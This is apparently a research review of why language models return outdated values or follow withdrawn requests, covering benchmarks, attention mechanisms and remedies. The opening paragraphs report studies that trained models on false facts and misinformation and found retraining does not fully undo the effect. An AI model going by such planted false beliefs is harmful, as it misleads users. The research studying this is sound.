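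Further training can restore the right answer without undoing all the effects of the false one. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cards as the capital. The models preferred the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct questions, but their yes-or-no answers led to the false card only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers to direct questions, but not the decisions that depended on them.

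Rewriting the false text before training avoids much of this. Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for a model trained on corrected versions and 1 of 36 for a model trained on unrelated text.

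## Why does a model return an old value when the new one is in its context?

When a delivery address, a budget or a user's request changes, a model can still answer with a value that used to be right. This is called an old-value error, or stale binding. If a user's diet changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, answering "gluten-free" is an old-value error, while answering "jazz" confuses the diet with another variable.

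Guo and colleagues, in *When Context Changes*, built a benchmark for such errors called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). A program works out the right answer to each question and sorts wrong answers into old values, values of other variables and everything else. In the simplest task, one variable receives a new value several times among unrelated lines, and the model has to give the latest. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had had only one value, however long the prompt was. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in prompts of 20 lines and 70% in prompts of 80 lines. With eight old values, its accuracy fell to 51% and 38% at those lengths. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable and two were values from elsewhere in the prompt.

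When the model wrongly returned one of eight old values, it gave the most recent of them 44% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. It never returned the first value.

Stronger models fail only after many more updates. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 prompts wrong, each time returning one of the two most recent old values. With 256 old values, it returned an old one in 32 of 36 prompts, even when it wrote a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, got all 36 right.

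CICM also contains 1,200 longer dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 589 of them and the current one in 471, but these figures partly reflect ambiguous wording. In half the dialogues, the user later says "I am still thinking about" an old choice, which could mean that the preference has changed back. When Guo and colleagues replaced this remark with a statement that the old choice was "no longer current", the share of old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. When they instead used a neutral remark that didn't name the old choice, the share was 17.0%.

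A reminder that a value is outdated can therefore make a model more likely to return that value, because the reminder repeats it. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the reminder came well before the question and 36.7% of the time when it came shortly before. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case.

Old-value errors may be less common outside tests designed to produce them. In two tests by other teams, they made up 1.4% of errors on BABILong and 25.9% on Entity Tracking.

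### Logs with thousands of operations

Guo and colleagues also made logs hard enough to challenge leading reasoning models. Each log describes a warehouse or a software release system with 16 slots, each holding one item. It lists 2,048 operations that move items around two, three or four slots, but an operation takes effect only if the log marks it as committed and as part of the live system. The model receives the starting contents, the rules and the whole log, and has to give the final contents of one slot.

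GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its failures, Opus reached the limit of 128,000 tokens without giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final contents of the slots.

All 13 wrong answers that Opus completed named an item that had been in the slot before, but this is little evidence about the cause. A slot can change contents hundreds of times in such a log, and there are only 16 items, so almost any wrong answer will name an item that was there earlier. In one case, Opus traced the item back correctly through 210 moves and then misread one operation, which looks more like an error in a long calculation than a missed update. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent could write a short program to replay the log.

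Another version of the task is closer to late recontextualization. Some operations in the log are marked as pending and take effect only if a later line confirms them. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly. It answered 16 of 17 correctly when the log kept the same sequence of changes but showed each operation in full at the line where it took effect. The difference is consistent with late confirmations being hard to apply, but the sample is too small to establish a real difference (p = 0.22). The team ran only 17 of the 40 scenarios it had prepared.

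Reasoning models did much better on tasks closer to ordinary office work. In 24 scenarios, they had to book venues or schedule sessions after a series of changes to the requirements, some of which withdrew earlier changes. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were refusals, incomplete responses or answers in an unusable format, so no usable answer made the wrong choice.

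### Proactive and retroactive interference

Old-value errors resemble what psychologists call proactive interference, in which older material makes newer material harder to recall, as when someone gives their previous phone number instead of their current one. The reverse, in which newer material makes older material harder to recall, is called retroactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as visual art and tools. Each category received between 3 and 400 values in mixed order, and the model had to report the last value of every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per category, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. For most models, accuracy fell to or toward zero.

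In one experiment, the stream stayed the same while the number of categories the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories but fell below 5% accuracy with all 46. Length alone therefore can't explain the failures. The number of old values can't fully explain them either, since each category had just as many when the model succeeded.

An instruction such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art", placed late in the stream, raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Many errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert an invented exchange in which the user asks for all the current values, the assistant answers, and the user announces a new task. With this exchange placed 120 updates before the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it otherwise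 did with 30 to 45. The method makes the model give less weight to everything before the exchange, so it would be a poor choice when some of the older information still matters.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams but asked for either the first or the last value in each category. With 3 values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on last values. Every model did better overall on first values. By contrast, people in comparable experiments usually lose old associations more readily than new ones.

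Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no statistically significant relationship. In their study, size accounted for 49% of the variation between models in recalling first values but only 6% in recalling last values. They suggest that their sample contained more models that use only part of their parameters for each token, so total size overstates capacity. They also had to estimate the size of the commercial models.

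They attribute the advantage of first values to the causal mask, which lets every later position attend to an early token and so gives early tokens more opportunities to influence what follows. They didn't test this inside any model, and other results don't fit it well. Qwen never returned the first value in the overwrite task. Wang and Sun found that when there were few updates, most errors came from values just before the right one. Errors came from much earlier values only as the number of updates grew.

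Some of the decline may have causes other than interference. In 42.5% of the errors on last values, the model gave no value for the category, which could happen if it failed to complete a long list. One small Llama model scored 0% on first values with 3 values per category and 76% with 300, so something other than interference must have affected its results.

The number of questions may also explain why reasoning seems to help in one study and not in others. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found an improvement in only one. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, OpenAI's o1 ranked first at recalling first values but 35th of 39 at recalling last values. GPT-5 scored only about half the possible points on last values in that study, but it made no mistakes with 256 old values when Guo and colleagues asked it for one value at a time. GPT-5 may also have reasoned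 less in Chattaraj and Raj's test, where they counted it among the models that don't reason by default.

### How models look up a value

The way a model finds a value that hasn't changed helps explain why old values compete with new ones. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using short stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds.

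Researchers found a process that they call a lookback. In a story with characters and containers of drinks, the model's hidden states at the word "coffee" store the drink together with a reference to its character and container. This reference, called the address, records their order of mention, roughly "second character, second container". The information stored with it is called the payload. When the model reaches a question about the drink, it builds a matching reference, called the pointer. The pointer serves as the attention query and the address as the key, so the model attends to "coffee" and retrieves the payload.

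In Llama-3-70B this happens in stages. From about layer 34 to layer 52, the last token's state encodes whether the answer is the drink mentioned first or second. The model then retrieves the drink itself between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues tested this by activation patching with a second story, in which the characters appeared in the opposite order and the answer was "tea". When they copied the last token's state from the second story into the first at one of the earlier layers, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which was correct for neither story. The copied state must have encoded something like "the drink mentioned first", which was beer in the original story. Copying the state after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because by then the state contained the drink itself.

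The process suits a model that reads left to right. At "coffee" the model has no access to the question that comes later, so it stores the information in a form that later positions can retrieve. The study used only stories for which the models had answered the question correctly, so it shows how retrieval works when it succeeds.

Models also seem to process changes when they reach the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models seven boxes and a series of operations that put objects in, removed them or moved them. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the boxes' contents from the last hidden state before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box that the question was about. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%.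 The model had gathered the information it needed about one box without keeping a full record of the others. This agrees with Oh and Demberg's finding that models apply a box swap only when they reach the question.

After reading "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models made "jar" a less likely answer in general, when they should have done so only for Box 2. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that models would make certain mistakes with removed objects, and confirmed that they did. Cancelling the effect inside the model partly fixed these mistakes.

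A changed value is a particular problem for a lookback. When a model reads "The meeting is on Thursday" and then "The meeting is on Monday", it stores both days under the same meeting's address. A pointer to the meeting's date will match both, unless the model also uses their order or the word "Correction" to tell them apart.

### What happens inside the model during an error

A model that gives an old value might have lost the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe on the last hidden state before the answer in their preference dialogues. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one, out of 21 possible values, an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. The hidden state therefore still contained the current value, although a probe can find information that the model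 doesn't use.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, got a seemingly opposite result with eight models that help users search for hotels, restaurants and other services. Just before a model wrote its search query, probes identified which of two values for a setting was current only 51% to 59% of the time on constructed dialogues, when guessing would give 50%. But the model hadn't yet named the setting it was about to fill in, whereas the question in Guo and colleagues' dialogues had already named the variable. In a related test, probes identified a value 18% to 31% of the time before the name of the setting and 62% to 94% of the time right after it. Like the box studies, this suggests that models retrieve a value only once it's clear which one is needed.

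Guo and colleagues next measured how models split their attention between old and current values. In Qwen, the share going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. Conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in all five models with reliable controls, but this also happened when the answer was right. Attention to old values is therefore a plausible cause of the errors in Qwen, but a much less certain one in the other models.

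They then used activation patching. For each of 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong, they wrote a version that it got right by giving the earlier assignments other variable names. The values and their positions stayed the same. They replaced parts of the failed run with the corresponding parts of the successful one and measured how much of the difference in preference for the current value this restored:

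| Part replaced | Difference restored |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | -0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | -21.3% |

The choice thus depends on late layers and on how well the old values match the question. Some effect from replacing the old keys was to be expected, since the replacements came from a prompt in which those values belonged to other variables. But the result shows where the causal mask could matter, since the key of "Thursday" still marks it as the day of the meeting even after a correction.

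Fixing the update may not be enough. In the very small model Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues copied the key of the current value from a successful run into failed ones. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. Of 121 errors, 39 were already developing right after the update. In the other 82, the model came to favour the old value only during the later text. The larger models made too few errors in this test for a similar analysis.

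Dokme and Heck found a similar change over time in larger models. They blocked attention to the place where the user had stated a value and measured how much less the model favoured that value. The average drop was 14.7 nats when the statement was still current and 6.3 nats for the same statement after the user had replaced it, so an outdated statement kept over 40% of its influence. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models no longer did, and the other four depended more on the old statement. However, the test blocked attention only to the original statements, and by then the models may have been reading the new value from later parts of the dialogue.

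### Competition for attention

Guo and colleagues explain old-value errors with a simplified model that has one attention layer and answers with each value as often as its share of attention, which depends on its matching score. Suppose the current value scores 1 higher than each of $n$ old values, which all score $s$. Its share is then

$$\frac{e^{s+1}}{e^{s+1}+n\,e^{s}}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-1}}$$

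If the current value's score is 1 higher than each old value's, its softmax share is 73% with one old value, 48% with three and 25% with eight. The share falls as old values are added, even though the current value's lead over each of them stays the same. To keep the share at 73% with $n$ old values, the lead would have to grow from 1 to $1+\ln n$, which is 3.1 for eight old values and 5.2 for 64.

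A more recent value doesn't necessarily get a higher score either. Many models encode position by rotating each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so the effect of distance on the score rises and falls in waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is 1 token before the question and the old one is 5 tokens before it, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Moving both values 5 tokens further away reverses those odds. Real models combine many waves of different lengths, which makes such complete reversals less likely, and they can learn other ways to track order.

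The equal scores in the worked example can't explain why a model returns an old value in most of the experiments, where the models always gave their most probable answer. With eight old values, the current one has a share of 25% and each old one only 9%, so the model would still return the current value. It can return an old value only if that value scores higher than the current one, or if later layers combine the support for several old values. Having more old values makes it more likely that one of them scores unusually high. In one attention head of Pythia-160M, when the model made an error, the strongest old value scored 0.26 higher than the current one on average, which made the odds about 1.3 to 1 in its favour.

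The simplified model also leaves out everything that happens in other heads and layers, including any reasoning the model writes. Competition within each category was the same with two categories as with 46, so the simplified model can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick found the latest values for two but not for 46.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

If a model returns old values because they get too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. To do this, Guo and colleagues added a number $\beta$ to the current value's scores and subtracted it from those of the old values, in selected attention heads at the last position of the prompt. This increases the current value's lead by $2\beta$. In the example with eight old values, $\beta=1$ would raise the lead from 1 to 3 and the share from 25% to 72%.

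They tested seven models on 960 dialogues from their preference set. They adjusted $\beta$ to each prompt for five of the models and used a fixed $\beta$ for the two larger Qwen models. For comparison, they tried stating the current value in a message before the question.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
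| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed $\beta$) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed $\beta$) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Redirecting attention kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right. The same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help the five models with an adjusted $\beta$, and redirecting attention the other way made all seven models worse. These results are good evidence that attention can control which value these models choose, but weaker evidence that misplaced attention caused the original errors, because a strong enough push towards the right value could also correct an error with another cause.

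The method isn't a practical remedy yet. It needs access to the model's internals and a program that recognises which value is current, and such a program could answer the question by itself. Restating the current value just before the question needs only the program, and it worked better in the Qwen and Mistral models. But in the two Llama models, about a third of the answers were still wrong after the restatement.

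Hiding the outdated statement from the model can also correct some of these errors. Dokme and Heck took search queries in which a model had used a value that the user had since replaced, and blocked attention to the place where the user first stated it. This corrected 17 of 28 queries (61%) by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 7% to 11% when they blocked unrelated text. Many errors remained, perhaps because the assistant's replies had repeated the old value or because the representations of later tokens already contained it.

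## Do models follow a request that the user changes during a conversation?

People rarely say everything they want in their first message. They later add, correct or drop details, and the model has to work out the current request from the whole conversation. A new detail leaves the earlier messages valid, whereas a correction or withdrawal makes part of them obsolete. Models have trouble with both kinds of change. If a model answers before it has all the details, it has to guess the missing ones, and a later detail can contradict the guess even when it contradicts nothing the user said.

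### A request revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when users only add details. They took 600 requests from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", then gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Other tasks involved writing code, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables and summaries of documents.

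Each of 15 models attempted the requests ten times in three forms. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, their scores averaged 95.1% of those with the original wording, so dividing the request into pieces did little harm by itself. When the pieces came in separate messages, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request over just two messages was enough to lower scores.

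Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. Let $S$ be a model's scores in its ten attempts at a request, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ the 90th and 10th percentiles of those scores. Aptitude $A$ measures the best attempts, and unreliability $U$ measures the gap between the best and the worst:

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. But on tasks where answers are only right or wrong, these measures may overstate how much of the loss comes from unreliability. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, as does one that succeeds in seven. A fall from ten successes to three would therefore leave aptitude unchanged.

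### Early answers and wrong assumptions

Laban and colleagues think models answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely too much on their own earlier answers. In the code and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Later answers also tended to be longer. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete request, which suggests that models patched their old drafts instead of starting again. Two models translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one.

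Models may answer early for reasons that also make them fail, so the timing of the first answer is weaker evidence than it looks. But the explanation fits how causal models work, because a wrong guess stays in the context and every later position can attend to it along with the user's messages.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that an early guess is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful. In their view, the failure comes from a mismatch between what the user wants and what the model assumes a typical user would want. They express the probability of a response $R$ to a conversation $C$ as a sum over the possible requests $I$ that the user might have in mind:

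$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training alone can't solve the second problem, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information.

One proposed remedy is a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes only that request to the assistant. The mediator follows rules that another model drew from earlier failures. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2's, in reasoning mode, from 60.8% to 81.9%. Both models scored over 90% when they received the full request at once.

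These gains support the idea that much of the loss comes from models failing to work out the request. They don't show that information was missing, because the simulated user has normally revealed every piece by the end of a conversation, and the same pieces are enough in a single message. One of the mediator's rules was to collect the user's details and ignore the assistant's replies, which fits Laban and colleagues' explanation well.

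Missing information also does not easily explain the results of a test with GPT-4o. The model scored 59.1% when the request came in pieces, 76.6% when the user restated all the pieces in a final message, and 90.9% when a new conversation began with all the pieces together. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have caused some of the drop in its score. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate the request, then start a new conversation with it.

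The claim about training also seems too strong. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tested five models and reports that training a model on its own behaviour with complete requests can largely close the gap. But Liu and colleagues are right that the simulated users are unusually passive. These users don't object when the model guesses wrongly, and the model may treat this as agreement.

### Revealing, revising and switching

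*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) compares revealing a request gradually with two other kinds of change. Someone looking for a restaurant reveals a detail by adding "I am vegan", and revises one by changing the location from New York to Brooklyn. If they stop searching and ask the assistant to book a table, they switch tasks, but some of the old details still apply. The researchers worked backwards from existing test questions so that each conversation ended with the original request and could be marked in the original way.

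The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed correctly. Each kind of change happens twice in a conversation, and the last row combines all three kinds.

| Change | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
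| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revising a detail twice had little effect, which agrees with the finding that strong models return old values only after many updates. Models had more trouble with task switches in mathematics and database work, and with gradually revealed details in web research. There were 200 mathematics questions but only 50 software repairs, so the small differences in the last column mean little. Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on the software repairs when all three changes occurred. GPT-5.1 kept reaching its limit of 100 tool calls per message, so its zero doesn't show that it misunderstood the request.

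After a switch, a model has to decide which of the old details still apply. When Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state the user's current request after each message, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. Reasoning didn't improve GPT-5.1's score on the mathematics conversations, which was 82% with reasoning and 83% without. A short period of training raised the much smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 64% to 76%, and the model did no worse on single messages.

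Revealing details gradually did much less harm in Tack and colleagues' mathematics conversations than in those of Liu and colleagues, where GPT-5.2's score fell from 94.5% to 69.6% on problems from the same source. Tack and colleagues' users gave at least one detail at the start and added more only twice, whereas Liu and colleagues split requests into as many pieces as possible. This may explain the difference, but neither study tested whether it does.

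### Additions, replacements and withdrawals

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, went further with IntentFlux, a benchmark from September 2026 in which users also withdraw requirements. It treats a request as a set of requirements $G_t$ that changes in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Add } g:&\quad G_{t+1}=G_t\cup\{g\}\\ \text{Delete } g:&\quad G_{t+1}=G_t\setminus\{g\}\\ \text{Replace } g \text{ with } g':&\quad G_{t+1}=(G_t\setminus\{g\})\cup\{g'\}\end{aligned}$$

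The conversations used by Zhang and colleagues contain two kinds of obsolete information: values that the user later replaces, and extra requirements that the user later withdraws. For example, a user might ask for a program in one language, add that it should print its results, and later change the language. After the last change, the user's requirements always match those of an existing test task, so the original marking still applies. Zhang and colleagues kept an extra requirement only if obeying it would change the mark. A model played the user and ended by asking for the answer without restating the request.

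The study tested eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Depending on the level, each requirement could have up to one, three or five obsolete values, and the conversation could include up to the same number of withdrawn requirements. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model got full marks.

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
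| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

These figures understate the loss, because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, where full marks are very hard to get. Gemini got none of those 42 fully right even with a single message. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 right with a single message and 33 at the hard level. None of the eight models is a leading one as of late 2026, but all are much newer than those in Laban and colleagues' study.

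Zhang and colleagues found that models often correctly left a withdrawn requirement out of their answer, but a common mistake in calls to software tools was to put a replacement value in the wrong place. In a larger test with 627 tasks, Gemini's score on such calls rose slightly, from 0.657 at the easy level to 0.705 at the hard level, while its score on one set of programming problems fell from 0.582 to 0.273. The benchmark therefore measures the total loss in performance from a changing conversation, not just the influence of obsolete text.

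### The effect of conversation length

Harder conversations were also longer, averaging 37.1 turns compared with 13.2 for easy ones. To test whether length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final request in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as those in which the request changed, and about as much text from the user. The average score, which includes partial marks, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in this control and 0.469 when the request changed.

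Extra turns alone therefore account for little of the loss. Tack and colleagues found the same for GPT-5.1 in mathematics. It scored 87.0% in conversations of four messages. When they added three more messages, it scored 87.5% if those messages repeated earlier ones and 82.0% if they changed the request again.

However, Zhang and colleagues' control gives the model every requirement at the start, which removes the additions along with the replacements and withdrawals. It therefore doesn't separate the effect of revising a request from the effect of revealing it gradually. A better comparison would reveal the same final requirements one by one, without any that are later replaced or withdrawn. The mathematics results also complicate the comparison, because the control scored 0.667, no better than the changing conversations and well below the 0.952 for a single message. Zhang and colleagues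 attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early.

### Withdrawn requirements

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested the effect of withdrawn requests in a programming task. The user asks for several extra functions that do nothing, withdraws one of these requests, and then asks the model to write the program. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model included the withdrawn function 1.1% of the time when there were two such requests and 40.3% of the time when there were eight. Occasionally, it also wrote a comment next to the function saying that it had removed it. Two stronger models never included the withdrawn function. The conversations contained no earlier answers by the model, so the Qwen model can't have copied the function from its own code, and the user's withdrawn request must have been enough to cause the error.

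A model can also correctly list a requirement as withdrawn and still follow it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested this with rules such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, which users added, changed and withdrew. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 11.0% of the obsolete rules, counting only rules that an answer would rarely satisfy by chance. They then trained it to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. The list was exactly right 92% of the time, but the model now obeyed 25.8% of the obsolete rules. Ordinary training in following rules also made the problem slightly worse. The rate fell to 4.2% only after further training to prefer the model's own answers that ignored withdrawn rules over those that obeyed them. In conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of rules, the rate fell less, from 13.0% for the original model to 9.4%.

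Naming a withdrawn rule can also make a model more likely to follow it. When Varshney and Yadav gave the original model a correct list of the current rules, it obeyed 8.4% of the obsolete ones. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", it obeyed 33.3% of them. A reminder that an old preference was outdated had a similar effect on a Qwen model in the tests of old-value errors. Zhu, however, found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced the errors, by about a third as much as a specification containing only the current requirements. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it's unclear when such a reminder helps.

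### Summaries and lists of current requirements

Many agent programs summarize long conversations to save space, and a summary could in principle leave out whatever no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues compared two such programs with StateForge, their own system for tracking the current requirements. They again used Qwen3.5-122B and tested it at the medium level of difficulty.

| Information given to the model | Average score |
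|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| Two-stage compression (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| Whole conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Whole conversation and the true final request | 0.549 |
| Final request alone, in a single message | 0.778 |

Summaries made little difference. A summary can contain both the old and the new value, so the model may still have to choose between them. Liu and colleagues also found that summaries hardly helped when users revealed a request gradually. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.6% to 54.7% with summaries, and to only 56.5% with a system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation.

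Summaries do work well for saving space. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the assistant's earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries, and the quality of new responses stayed about the same. But 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation, and many others needed only the last exchange. Real conversations may therefore require much less tracking than IntentFlux, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users have this problem.

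StateForge has a model update a list of requirements after every user message. When the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, this model deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. StateForge then inserts the list just before the user's latest message, so the current requirements are close to where the model starts its answer. It also tracks the required format and can have the answer regenerated if the first one doesn't match that format.

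StateForge's improvement of 0.100 over the plain conversation was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171). But the improvement may not come from the way StateForge tracks requirements, since a plain recap of the conversation may work just as well. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.441 and 0.403, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

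In a further test, the model worked as an agent in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. With partial credit counted, it scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same, 0.594 when the request changed, and 0.720 when the user restated the complete final request at the end. However, it fully completed 19% of the tasks in each condition.

### Why a gap remains

In IntentFlux, the model scored 0.549 when the true final request was added to the conversation and 0.778 when it was given that request alone, so a perfect list of requirements would not have solved the problem. Tack and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-5.5 on database queries. After task switches, restating the correct request with each message raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request was given in a single message. Like GPT-4o with its final recap, these models did worse than in a new conversation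 even though the conversation contained the correct request.

The remaining loss may come partly from the model still attending to obsolete requirements, and partly from conclusions it has already drawn from them, such as advice to book a hotel for the night before the old meeting date. If a user no longer needs vegan food, a list of current requirements will omit "vegan", but any vegan restaurants that the assistant has already picked are still in the conversation. A summary might even keep their names but lose the reason for choosing them. StateForge removes such conclusions from its list, but they remain in the full conversation, which stays in the context. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the loss these conclusions cause.

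Starting a new conversation avoids the problem but also discards useful information, unless the user or the model can restate the request correctly. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, instead try to find the interpretation that caused a failure. In their example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The user then rejects the flight the assistant proposes, which shows that something went wrong but not which of the assistant's records is wrong.

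Their method, Loci, estimates the probability $b(x)$ that the user wants flight $x$, given all the records and the rejection. It then gives each record $i$ a score:

$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

$\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the record allows flight $x$ and 0 if the record excludes it, so the score is the total probability of the excluded flights. If the user probably wants one of the evening flights, the record about 6 p.m. gets a high score. Loci removes records with very high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores and keeps the rest. Across four subject areas, it needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative. But it requires a limited set of possible answers and a separate record of each interpretation, and the tests assumed that users always answered its questions correctly.

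## Can a model be redirected while it is reasoning or acting?

In most tests of changed requests, the user waits for the model to finish its reply before changing the request. But reasoning models can take minutes to answer and agents can work for hours, so a user who notices a mistake may not want to wait. According to *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025), a model that receives new input while it is reasoning normally has to discard its unfinished thoughts or complete them first. Another option is to insert the new information into the reasoning and let the model continue. This saves the useful part of the work but also keeps every conclusion drawn from the old request.

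### Updates inserted into the reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how well this works. They first let each model reason to the end of a problem to see how long its reasoning was. They then cut the reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted an update that changed the right answer, and let the model continue. If $q$ is the question, $r_{:X}$ the first fraction $X$ of the reasoning and $u$ the update, the model $M$ runs twice:

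$$M(q)\mapsto r_{:X},\qquad M(q,r_{:X},u)\mapsto (r'_{X:},a')$$

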